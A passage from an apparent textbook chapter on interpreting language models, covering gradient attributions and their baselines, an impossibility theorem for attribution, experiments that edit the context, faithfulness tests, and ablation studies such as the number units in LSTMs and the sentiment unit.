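Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, used conductance to study how four transformers, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 8B, use a context of ten words. They had to separate the effect of a word's position from the effect of the word itself, because some words usually come first in a sentence and others rarely do. They moved a ten-word window through each text one word at a time, so that every word they counted appeared once at each of the ten positions. They then averaged the conductance at each position over the same set of words.

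The curves were almost identical across eight texts and a version with the words in random order, with correlations above 0.99. In early layers, the last two positions had 30 to 40% of the conductance, compared with 20% if it were spread evenly across positions. Their share rose with depth, and in the final layer nearly all the conductance was at the last position. Rahimi and colleagues describe this as a recency bias that increases with depth.

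This trend is weak evidence about which *words* the models use. The method scores the hidden vector at each position, and in a transformer that vector collects information from earlier words. In Brunner and colleagues' measurements of BERT, the word at a position typically accounted for 31% of the sensitivity of its own hidden vector after the first layer, and 11% after the last. These transformers also compute the next-token prediction from the last position alone, so the final layer would show complete "recency" even in a model that used all ten words equally. The rise with depth may show only that information moves to the last position before the model predicts.

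This problem affects the comparison between types of words less, because it compares words within the same layer. Function words, such as "the" and "of", had a larger share of their conductance at the last positions than content words did, and a smaller share at the first positions. Both differences appeared in all four models.

### What an attribution can't reveal

In a second network, the subject adds 8 s1 to y directly, without tanh. From the zero baseline, the subject's integrated gradient is about 8 in both networks. But a small change to the subject's embedding has a large effect in the second network and almost none in the practice network. Someone who knows only that the attribution is 8 can't tell which network produced it.

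*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for every method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular method, have both properties.

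The theorem concerns tests that use attributions to choose between two hypotheses about how the output behaves as one feature of a given input moves within an interval around its current value. The hypotheses could be, for example, that the output rises and that it falls. Each test has two worst-case success rates, one over the models for which the first hypothesis is true and one over the models for which the second is true. The theorem states that these two rates add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves.

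The proof needs two assumptions.

1. The baseline is at least partly outside the interval. A zero vector or a different token normally is, unless the interval is very wide.
2. The set of possible models is rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour inside the interval with any simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can do this.

Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the total change in the model's output from the baseline. If the model can vary freely enough outside the interval, we can give that total any value without changing the model's behaviour inside it. Any attribution is therefore compatible with any local behaviour.

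The theorem is about what we can't infer from an attribution method that satisfies its two requirements, as integrated gradients do. Sarpong and Commey inaccurately summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

The result is about the worst case, so it leaves open whether attributions are informative for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. They used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all cases. Simpler local methods, including the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. None of the experiments used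 language models.

The theorem also does not rule out several uses of gradients. An integrated gradient still gives the correct total difference from its baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for a small enough change to a feature, the plain gradient is a perfect test of whether the output is sensitive to it. And we can always run the model on changed inputs. In their example, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect with over 90% reliability whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features. This takes little compute for a small language model. The names model has only 27³ = 19,683 possible contexts, so we can run all of them.

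### Choosing the baseline

The baseline determines what an integrated gradient means. The table shows the attributions for "the dogs near the fence" in the practice network.

| Baseline for both nouns | y at the baseline | Subject | Nearer noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0.0 | 8.0 | −0.1 |
| "fence" | −8.1 | 16.0 | 0 |
| "fences" | 8.1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Each of the four words in turn, averaged | 0.0 | 8.0 | −0.1 |

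All four rows are correct. In the third, the subject gets no credit because "dogs" and "fences" are both plural. Someone who chose that baseline carelessly might conclude that the network ignores the subject.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero vector. They acknowledge that it isn't a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so zero can stand for a word with no importance. This argument doesn't carry over well to the names model, whose embeddings start with a length of about 3 and have no penalty to shrink them. A rare letter's embedding therefore doesn't become short just because the letter hardly matters. Averaging over real tokens, as in the last row of the table, compares the context with typical alternatives, so the attribution doesn't depend on where zero lies among the embeddings.

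In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue for training the model to handle the baseline input. They work at Guide Labs, and the argument supports the design of the company's own model, Steerling-8B. An ordinary language model never sees a zero vector during training, so its output for one may reflect only how it reacts to strange inputs. Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, trained to make predictions when some tokens have been replaced by a mask. The mask's embedding therefore comes to represent "no information at this position", and Madsen and colleagues use it as the baseline for integrated gradients.

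This is an improvement at the baseline, where the model's output is now meaningful. It helps less along the rest of the path, because training includes only the two ends, the mask and the actual token. The embeddings in between, like a zero vector, don't occur in training, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as running through states the model was trained on. The method also remains complete and linear, so the theorem still applies. The paper's four interpretability metrics concern the model's internal concepts, so they don't test whether the input attributions are right.

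A trained mask may not be neutral either. Piskorz and colleagues found that adding extra masks to the prompt lowered the accuracy of LLaDA's base version by up to 23 points, while adding a row of full stops instead lowered it by at most 3. The model evidently treated the masks as something other than missing information. Those masks came after the question, as blanks to fill in, so the result may not apply to a mask that replaces a word in the middle of a context. Fine-tuning the model to give the same answer whatever the number of masks reduced the effect considerably. It's still worth checking that a mask is neutral before using it as a baseline.

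This would be easy to try with the names model. A mask character would add one row of ten parameters to the embedding table, and during training we would replace randomly chosen context characters with it. We could then also replace a single character with the mask and measure how the prediction changes, which avoids the path and its unfamiliar embeddings.

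## What happens when the words of the context are really changed?

A gradient describes a tiny change that matches no real word, but we can edit the text and run the model again. In the practice network, changing the subject's number moves y by 16, and changing the nearer noun's number moves it by 0.2. These edits rank the two nouns correctly, unlike the gradient.

Each edit is an intervention on the input, so any difference in the output is an effect of the edit. Most edits change several things at once, so it is harder to tell which of those changes had the effect.

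### Four kinds of edit

| Edit | What it changes | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation: keep only the last n tokens | All earlier words, and the length | The recent words and their order |
| Deletion: remove chosen words | Those words, the length, and the distance of everything before them | The other words and their order |
| Replacement: put other words in their place | Those words | The length, and the position of every other word |
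| Shuffling: reorder some of the words | Their order, and which words are neighbours | The set of words, and the length |

In a model with a fixed window, deleting one letter can change the character at more than one position. To predict the last letter of "emma", the names model takes "emm" as input. If we delete one m, the input becomes ".em", which differs from "emm" in two of its three positions.

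When a word is replaced, the choice of new word determines which properties change. Replacing "dogs" with "fence" changes both the subject's number and whether it is alive. Using "dog" instead changes only the number, and using "fences" changes only whether the subject is alive. Shuffling can have a large effect without changing any word. Turning "the dogs near the fence" into "the fence near the dogs" moves y from 7.9 to −7.9.

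Truncation makes the text start abruptly, and the model may react to that as well as to the missing words. *Learning from Context* (2026) therefore adds a shuffling test, which keeps the first word and the last few tokens in place and reorders the words between them. Shuffling keeps the length the same, but it also preserves the topic and any repeated words, which can still help the prediction.

### How far back LSTMs looked

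Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, applied all four kinds of edit to LSTM language models trained on news and Wikipedia text. They edited the context only at test time and averaged the results over three models with different seeds. They measured the rise in average loss, where a rise of 0.01 nats is a 1% rise in perplexity.

First they truncated the context to find the length at which perplexity came within about 1% of its value with unlimited context. This length was about 150 tokens on the news text and 250 on Wikipedia, which is where the often-quoted figure of 200 comes from. Changing the model's size changed its perplexity but not this length. The figure is an average and depends on the 1% threshold. For determiners such as "the", the models relied only on the last 10 tokens, while infrequent words needed more than 200.

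To test word order, they gave the models 300 tokens and shuffled a window of 20 at various distances from the token being predicted. The loss rose sharply when the window covered the most recent 20 tokens and hardly at all when it was further back. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens away had no effect. Replacing those same distant words with random text raised the loss, so the models were using the words but not their order.

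The deletion experiments included a control that removed the same number of words at random. Removing all the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs more than 5 tokens back raised perplexity by about 65%, compared with 17% for the control. Removing the function words raised it by about 15%, roughly the same as a random deletion of that size. Without the control, the 15% increase would look like evidence that the model relies on function words in particular.

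### The same tests on transformers

In *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?*, Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) ran similar tests on the Routing Transformer, a model with 490 million parameters that reads up to 8,192 tokens. On a collection of old books, its perplexity stopped improving beyond about 2,000 tokens of context. Shuffling or replacing up to 6,000 of the most distant tokens had little effect on its average perplexity.

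But the effects on a few tokens were much larger than this average. In one book, Sun and colleagues changed the heading "Chapter IV" to "Chapter V", 2,300 tokens before the next chapter heading. The loss on the "V" of that next heading rose by more than 10. Words whose last occurrence was over 2,000 tokens back also became easier to predict as the context grew. Deleting the distant copies of these words raised the loss on them, but deleting distant copies of a word that also occurred nearby did not. So even if deleting a distant copy of a word has no effect, the model may still use such a copy when there is none nearby.

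Researchers still use the shuffling test, sometimes to study language rather than models. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026), for example, compares the perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on intact and shuffled contexts of up to 1,024 tokens.

### Lost information, false information and strange input

The main objection to these experiments is that the model was trained on ordinary text, so its loss on a shuffled paragraph may rise because the input is unfamiliar, and not because shuffling removed something useful. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledge this and call their measured losses upper bounds. They also report a sign of this problem. Cutting their LSTM's context to 13 tokens raised perplexity by 25%, but in another group's experiments, an LSTM trained with only 13 tokens of context was 8% worse than one with unlimited context.

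The practice network shows that a test can overstate how much information an edit removes for reasons other than the strangeness of the edited contexts. The table gives the network's average loss after several edits, next to the lowest loss any network could reach if trained on contexts edited in the same way.

| Edit | Practice network | Best network trained on the edited contexts |
|---|---|---|
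| None | 0.0003 | 0 |
| Subject replaced by the zero vector | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Subject replaced by a random noun | 4.0 | 0.69 |
| The two nouns put in random order | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| Nearer noun replaced by a random noun | 0.0003 | 0 |

A random subject is normal input, since any pair of nouns can occur in this task. The loss reaches 4.0 because the edit replaces true information with false information. Half of the random subjects have the wrong number, and the network then gives the correct verb a probability of about 0.0003. A network trained on such contexts would learn to ignore the subject and give each verb a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The zero vector is the only strange input in the table, and it does no extra harm here.

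The LSTMs showed a similar difference. When the next word had already occurred nearby, deleting the earlier copies raised perplexity by almost 9%, and replacing them with other words raised it by up to 14%.

### Training on the altered text

O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, dealt with the objection by training a new model for each edit. They trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on about 103 million words of Wikipedia. One model saw 512 extra tokens of earlier context intact, one saw no extra tokens, and each of the others saw the extra tokens after a particular edit. From the losses on held-out text, they computed

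share of information removed = (L_edited − L_full) / (L_none − L_full)

The share of information removed is 0 if the edited tokens are as useful as the originals and 1 if they are useless. For the practice task, putting the nouns in random order removes 0.35 / 0.69, or about half, of the information. If we used the loss of the original network instead, the same formula would give almost 300%.

O'Connor and Andreas measured this for predictions up to 256 tokens after the edited text ("mid-range") and for the next 256 ("long-range").

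| Edit to the 512 earlier tokens | Mid-range | Long-range |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Cut into groups of three words and shuffle the groups | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle the words within each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the sentences, keeping each intact | 17% | 14% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Replace with still earlier text from the same document | 55% | 69% |

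The last row is evidence against the idea that distant context only tells the model the topic, because text on the same topic from further back was a poor substitute. The abstract states that shuffling words within sentences and deleting everything except nouns each remove less than 15% of the information at both distances, but the paper's results show 55% for the shuffling at long range and 20% for the deletion at mid-range.

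The percentages in the table are also shares of a small improvement. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%, so the 84% corresponds to a rise in perplexity of roughly 3%.

At long range, a model given only the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs predicted better than one given the full text. Deleting words can't add information, so this result can't be taken literally as a measurement of information. O'Connor and Andreas suspect that the full-text model overfitted its training data. The measure therefore depends on the architecture and the amount of training text, as well as on the language.

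### Two designs, two questions

Editing the context at test time shows what a trained model uses, while retraining on edited text shows what a model of that kind could use, and the results can differ in either direction. O'Connor and Andreas also applied their edits at test time only. Shuffling words within groups of three did fairly little damage in both designs. Deleting whole classes of words did a lot of damage at test time but hardly any when the models were trained on such text.

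| Edit | Same model, edited at test time | Model trained on edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last 13 tokens | Perplexity up 25% (LSTM) | Perplexity up 8% (another LSTM) |
| Delete function words | Perplexity up about 15%, starting 5 tokens back (LSTM) | Slightly better predictions at long range (transformer) |
| Shuffle distant words | No effect beyond 50 tokens (LSTM) | Perplexity up roughly 3% at long range (transformer) |

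In the last row, the effect is larger with retraining. This can happen because an edit at test time can't reveal information that the model ignores but another model could use. But the rows compare different models and texts, so the table is only a rough guide to how much the design matters.

The names model takes little compute to train, so we can run both tests. We could sort the three characters alphabetically in every example and retrain the model to find out how much their order helps prediction. Sorting them only at test time would measure how much the existing model depends on their order. O'Connor and Andreas needed roughly 100 training runs for their comparisons, which would not be feasible for a very large model.

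### Do gradient rankings predict the effect of an edit?

If an attribution method is faithful, meaning that it ranks tokens correctly, editing the top-ranked tokens should change the prediction most. For "the dogs near the fence", the gradient ranks "fence" highest, but setting the embedding of "fence" to zero leaves the probability of the plural verb at 0.9997. Setting the embedding of "dogs" to zero lowers it to 0.47.

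Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on larger models in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. Their disruption score is the probability of the correct token after they set the top-ranked embeddings to zero, which should be low. Their recovery score is the probability after they set all the other embeddings to zero, which should be high. They summarise each score over different numbers of tokens and subtract disruption from recovery, so a higher total is better. These are the totals for Llama 3.1 8B.

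| Ranking | Completing facts | Answering from a passage | Judging film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Plain gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Their own method | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Jantsch and colleagues report results for 11 combinations of model and task, using five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The plain gradient beat the random ranking in only 3 of these combinations, while integrated gradients beat it in 10. We'd expect this if saturation is common in trained models, although the test doesn't identify the cause. Gradient times input is meant to estimate the effect of shrinking an embedding to zero, so it did surprisingly badly. The estimate is apparently poor for such a large change, or for changing many tokens at once.

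### Comparing edits that keep the same amount

Comparing two edits is unfair if one leaves more of the text in place. Khandelwal and colleagues avoided this by deleting the same number of random words for comparison. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies the problem in a published faithfulness test, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score and sets the rest to zero. If a method gives every word a high score, the test keeps most of the text and the prediction hardly changes.

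On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while gradient-based methods kept about 18 to 21. Because they kept more words, the random scores did better on the test, with 0.132 compared with less than 0.09 for the gradient-based methods. Taken at face value, this would mean that random scores explain the model better than its gradients do.

To correct this, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a fixed target. For example, α = 2 turns scores of 0.9 and 0.5 into 0.81 and 0.25, which lowers their average from 0.7 to 0.53 but keeps their order. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words, and the comparison covers targets from 5% to 95%.

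After the correction, random scores had the lowest average on this test for both models, but most methods beat them only when the test kept more than about half of the words. The plain gradient did about as well as integrated gradients, which conflicts with the results of Jantsch and colleagues. One evaluation uses only the ranking and the other also uses the size of the scores. This may explain the difference, but neither result is settled yet.

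The correction equalises the number of words, not the information in them or the strangeness of the result. Huang and Chan note that contexts with zeroed embeddings may still differ from natural text. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid zeros by averaging over replacements that the model itself finds plausible. The score of a token is

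A = ln [ P(response | prompt) / Σ_v P(v | rest of prompt) · P(response | prompt with v in its place) ]

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and weights each candidate v by its probability at that position, given the words on both sides. A language model only predicts forwards, so Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to compute these weights from how well each candidate predicts the words that follow it.

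In the practice task, all four nouns are equally plausible in either position. For the plural verb after "the dogs near the fence", "dogs" gets a score of ln(0.9996 / 0.5) = 0.69, and "fence" gets −0.00003. The second score is negative because "fence" makes the plural verb slightly less likely than the average alternative does. The method averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm, so it avoids the earlier inflated figure of 4.0.

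The method needs a run for every token in the vocabulary at every position, which takes a lot of compute for a large model but only 27 runs per position in the names model. In tests on six models, including GPT-2, it usually beat five other methods or came close to the best. Those tests used only seven prompts, so they are weak evidence that it is more accurate.

### Which units carry the effect?

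Editing the context can show that a word affects a prediction, and by how much, but not which hidden units are responsible. Suppose we raise the output weight of h1 in the practice network from 4 to 8 and lower that of h2 from 4 to 0. The two units always have the same activation, so y stays the same for every context. No edit to the words can therefore distinguish the original network from the changed one, even though h2 affects the verb only in the original.

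To separate the units, we have to keep the words fixed and set the activations directly.

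## What does switching off one hidden unit show?

The simplest way to set an activation directly is ablation. We replace only one unit's activation with a value that carries no information about the current input, then measure how the output changes. The change can come from the information we removed or from the value we put in. In the practice network, setting units to zero makes h3, which carries no information, look far more important than the two units that determine the verb.

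### The procedure

1. Choose a behaviour and a set of inputs that test it, such as verb agreement in sentences with a second noun between the subject and the verb.
2. Choose a measure of how well the model does, and compute it for the intact model.
3. Replace the activation of one unit on every input, let each run continue, and compute the measure again. The difference is the unit's effect.
4. Restore the unit and repeat the third step for every other unit.
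5. Compare each effect with the distribution of effects over all units.

The last step matters because removing almost any unit from a trained network makes it slightly worse. A rise in loss of 0.01 nats is striking only if removing a typical unit raises the loss by far less, such as 0.0001 nats.

The choice of measure can change the answer. The table shows what happens in the practice network when we set one unit to zero.

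| Unit set to zero | Accuracy | Mean loss (nats) | Mean log-odds of the correct verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.0003 | 8.0 |
| h1 | 100% | 0.018 | 4.0 |
| h3 | 50% | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| h4 | 100% | 0.0003 | 8.0 |

Setting h3 to zero subtracts 12 from y in every sentence. The log-odds of the correct verb fall from 8 to −4 for plural subjects and rise from 8 to 20 for singular ones, so the average stays at 8 even though half of the verbs are now wrong. Setting h1 to zero doesn't affect accuracy, because it halves the log-odds without changing which verb is more likely. It's worth computing more than one measure and reporting each type of sentence separately.

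### Testing a thousand units

A unit's measured effect depends partly on which sentences are in the test set. Researchers often count an effect as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If we apply this rule to 1,300 units that have nothing to do with the behaviour, we would expect about 65 to pass.

*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes two standard corrections. The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.004% for 1,300 units. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. It is less strict, so it misses fewer real effects.

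*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon showed "significant" responses to photographs of people, because the analysis had no such correction. The paper reproduces the mistake by correlating the activations of a network that had learned nothing with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. Some correlations passed the 5% threshold, though according to the paper they would probably not survive either correction.

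Picking the largest effect also exaggerates it. If 1,000 units have no real effect and we measure each with some random error, the largest measured effect will be about 3.2 standard deviations above zero on average. We can avoid this by choosing the units on one set of sentences and measuring their effect on another. For the names model, we can instead run every possible context, because the effect on each context then has no sampling error.

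Neither remedy fixes a test that only looks for correlations. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) ran simulations in which some irrelevant units correlated with relevant ones. Testing each unit's association with the label separately almost always produced at least one false finding. The paper's alternative starts with groups of units, and tests a single unit only if every group that contains it has passed. This kept the rate of false findings near its target, but it needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to reliably detect two units that carried much the same information. Ablation deals with such correlations more directly, because we change one unit while the others keep their normal values.

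### What to put in the unit's place

There are four common choices.

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over the test inputs.
- Resample ablation uses the value the unit takes on another input, drawn at random each time.
- Optimal ablation uses the single constant that does the least damage.

The table gives the rise in the practice network's mean loss, in nats.

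| Unit | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 or h2 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.35 | 0.018 |
| h3 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The activation of h3 is 0.9999 on every input, so replacing it with its mean (mean ablation) changes nothing. On these inputs h3 is never zero, and the rest of the network relies on h3's usual value to cancel the −12. Setting h3 to zero does have a real effect of 2.0 nats, but this doesn't show that h3 carries any information about the sentence.

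Resampling h1 reduces performance about 20 times as much as the other methods do. Half of the time, the random input has a subject of the same number, and nothing changes. The other half of the time, h1 gets the opposite value and cancels h2, so the model's choice depends on the weak shortcut from the nearer noun. Accuracy falls to 75%. The edit replaces true information with false information, as the random nouns did in the experiments on context.

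Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two kinds of harm deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the unit carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value itself, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or put the network in a state that never occurred in training. They want to measure deletion alone, so they replace the component's activation with the constant a* that gives the lowest average loss, to see how well the model could do without the component.

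No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage than a*. If a method draws the replacement at random, its average loss is an average of the losses from each possible constant, so it can't be lower than the loss from a*, the constant with the lowest loss. Zero and mean ablation already use a constant, so they can at best tie with a*. Any extra damage from another method must therefore be spoofing, because a* removes the same information and does less damage.

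The mean isn't always close to the best constant. Suppose 90% of the test sentences for the practice network have plural subjects. The mean of h1 is then 0.8, and fixing h1 at that value pushes the network towards the plural verb even when the subject is singular. Mean ablation increases the loss by 0.038 nats, compared with 0.018 for zero ablation. The best constant, about 0.28, increases it by 0.011.

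Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small. The model had to supply the recipient's name in unfinished sentences where one of two named people gives something to the other. They ablated attention heads and whole blocks of hidden units. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zeroing, 33% as much as mean ablation and 18% as much as resampling. So most of the damage that the older methods measured on this task was spoofing. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared zero, mean and resample ablation with another method of their own, and found that the least damaging method depends on the model and the test conditions.

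Optimal ablation doesn't remove spoofing entirely, since every available value may convey some information to the rest of the network. The other replacements have a similar problem. The mean of h1 in the balanced test set is 0, but h1 is always close to 1 or −1 in normal use. Resampling uses only real values, but it combines them in ways that never occur, such as h1 high and h2 low. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) therefore treat ablation as a stress test and don't assume that the resulting errors show what a component normally does. They zeroed weights in five models with about a billion parameters and got similar results when they used average weights instead.

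Mean ablation seems a sensible default for a small model. Optimal ablation is a good check on it, because finding the best constant for one unit only requires searching over one number. A large difference between the effects of zero and mean ablation suggests that a unit acts partly as a constant offset, as h3 does.

### Two number units in an LSTM

The best-known search of this kind is described in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. The model had two layers of 650 hidden units and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, and was trained on Wikipedia. The researchers gave it the beginnings of sentences such as "the boy near the car greets the guy", with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right form of the verb a higher probability than the wrong one. Then they set each of the 1,300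 units to zero in turn.

Units 776 and 988, both in the second layer, stood out. A dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10 points.

| Subject | Noun in between | Intact | 776 set to zero | 988 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plural | singular | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| plural | plural | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| singular | plural | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| singular | singular | 99.2% | – | – |

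These effects are too large to come from picking the best of 1,300 chance results. With 600 sentences, the standard error of an accuracy is at most about 2 points, and the largest fall is 44 points. Switching off any other unit did not consistently reduce accuracy to about chance in the difficult sentences, where the two nouns differ in number.

The measured effect of removing a unit depended on the test sentences. On a set of sentences from real text, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 lowered it by less than 10 percentage points. A researcher who tested only these sentences would probably have missed unit 988, the singular unit.

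### Why two opposite deficits are better evidence than one

Switching off unit 988 harms only sentences with singular subjects. Without this result, two other explanations could account for the first two rows of the table, even if unit 776 had nothing to do with number. Plural subjects might be harder for this model, so that any serious damage affects them first, or the model might fall back on singular verbs whenever something goes wrong. Neither explanation fits the result for unit 988, because one general weakness can't produce errors in opposite directions. Neuropsychologists use the same argument, called a double dissociation, when one patient has lost ability A but kept B and another has lost B but kept A.

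A small change to the practice network shows a gap in the argument. Replace the constant −12 with a fifth unit whose activation is always 0.9999 and whose output weight is −12. Setting h3 to zero makes every plural sentence wrong, as before. Setting the fifth unit to zero adds 12 to y, making it 20 for plural subjects and 4 for singular ones, so every singular sentence is wrong. The two units produce opposite and perfectly selective deficits, although neither carries information about number. Roll and colleagues mention a related result from 1993, in which Plaut and Shallice produced crossed deficits in a network without separate modules for the two abilities.

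Mean ablation would identify the two constant units, since it would leave their values unchanged. The LSTM study only set units to zero in its search, but it also recorded the activations of units 776 and 988 as the model read a sentence, and these show that neither is constant.

### How the number units store the subject

Each LSTM unit has a memory cell, C, which it updates at every word:

C_t = f_t C_(t−1) + i_t C̃_t

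h_t = o_t tanh(C_t)

Here C̃_t is a candidate for the new content, between −1 and 1. The three gates f, i and o lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old content stays, the input gate i sets how much of the candidate enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the cell reaches the rest of the network. If f = 1 and i = 0, the cell keeps its content unchanged, whatever word comes next.

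This is nearly what happens in unit 988 when the subject is singular.

1. At the subject, the input gate opens and the forget gate clears the old content, so the cell takes a strongly negative value.
2. Between the subject and the verb, the input gate is almost closed and the forget gate stays high. The second noun therefore can't overwrite the first.
3. Just before the verb, the output gate opens and the stored value affects the prediction.

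Unit 776 follows the same pattern for plural subjects, except that its input gate is still slightly open at the word right after the subject. The researchers speculate that this helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun determines whether the subject is singular or plural.

This pattern may also explain why each deficit is selective. Unit 988 takes in little when the subject is plural, so setting it to zero in those sentences removes little. Zero is probably close to a neutral value for these two units, which makes zero ablation less of a problem for them than for h3.

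The output weights fit this account. For both units, the weights to singular verbs cluster separately from the weights to plural verbs. The singular unit stores a negative value and has negative weights to singular verbs, so their product is positive and raises those verbs' logits. Two arbitrary units chosen for comparison show no such separation.

The gates have to open and close at the right words, so something must track where the subject ends and the verb begins. A regression on the hidden activations was good at predicting how many phrases are still open at each word (R² = 0.85), and it gave a few units unusually large weights. One of them, unit 1150, has a cell value that stays positive from the subject to its verb, even across another clause with its own verb, and drops right afterwards. Its connections to the number units are among the strongest they receive: 8.1 and 11.2 standard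 deviations from the average connection for the two forget gates, and −16.2 and −7.2 for the two input gates. While unit 1150 is positive, it therefore pushes both number units to keep their stored values and block new input.

The evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for the number units. Setting either 776 or 988 to zero on its own brought accuracy down to about chance, but setting 1150 to zero did not. Setting the whole group of syntax units to zero reduced accuracy on the difficult sentences more than doing the same to almost all of 1,000 random groups of the same size, with p-values from below 0.001 to 0.052. But that result concerns the group, and the evidence for unit 1150's specific role comes from its activity and its weights.

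Other units besides 776 and 988 also carry information about number. In simple sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", removing any single unit did not lower accuracy. A linear probe could still decode the subject's number from the activations of the units other than 776 and 988, until the second noun arrived and the probe's answers reversed. The researchers identified ten "short-range" units that follow the number of the most recent noun. Removing all ten lowered accuracy on the simple sentences significantly more than removing ten random units did, a comparison based on 1,000 random groups.

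### Twenty Italian models

A result from one trained network could be an accident of its starting weights. Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) repeated the search in Italian with one existing LSTM and 19 more that they trained with different seeds (*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*). They ranked each model's 1,300 units by the effect of removing each one alone, then removed the top one, the top two, and so on up to the top ten.

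When a plural subject was followed by a singular noun, switching off fewer than four units reduced every model's accuracy to chance, and the average model needed two. Switching off more units pushed accuracy below chance, because the models then chose the singular verb most of the time. In 19 of the 20 models, the top unit stored the subject's number until the verb, using the same pattern of gates as in English.

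In 7 of those 19 models, the top unit stored both singular and plural, with a positive value for one and a negative value for the other, whereas the English model used two separate units. Calling such a unit "the plural unit" would describe only part of what it does. Switching off the top unit hurt the Italian models mainly on plural subjects, and they still did fairly well on singular ones. The argument from two opposite deficits therefore doesn't apply to them, and the case for what these units store depends more on their recorded activity.

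Lakretz and colleagues also tested grammatical gender, with sentences like "il bambino accanto alla madre è bello" ("the boy next to the mother is handsome"), where the adjective must be masculine. Removing three units brought average accuracy close to chance, to 56% when the subject was masculine and the other noun feminine, and 52% in the reverse case.

### The sentiment unit

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. One unit became famous for how well it separated positive from negative film reviews. A threshold on its activation classified 92.30% of test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that the network keeps nearly all its information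 about sentiment in that one unit.

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. The other 4,095 units add little to what the sentiment unit provides, but this would also be true if they carried the same information. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) checked whether they do by leaving out the sentiment unit.

| Units the classifier can use | Film reviews (IMDB) | Short film reviews (SST) |
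|---|---|---|
| All | 92.28% | 91.76% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 91.46% | 88.52% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.77% | 91.87% |

Removing the sentiment unit barely changed accuracy, and the classifier did slightly better without it on the short reviews. Most of the 1,000 classifiers that were each trained on 100 randomly chosen units also beat the sentiment unit on the short reviews.

Donnelly and Roegiest use "ablation" for a different experiment from the one in this section. They removed the unit from a classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier, but left the language model unchanged. Their result shows where sentiment can be decoded, but not how the model's own predictions would change without the unit.

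Radford and colleagues tested the unit's effect on the model's predictions by fixing it at 1 or −1 while the model generated text. The reviews came out positive or negative to match, although some of the negative ones contained positive sentences. This is causal evidence that the unit affects the text, but they published only samples, with no count of how often the sentiment matched and no comparison with other units. Together, the two papers support the modest claim that the unit can influence the sentiment of the output and that many other units also carry information about sentiment.

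### Random units as a control

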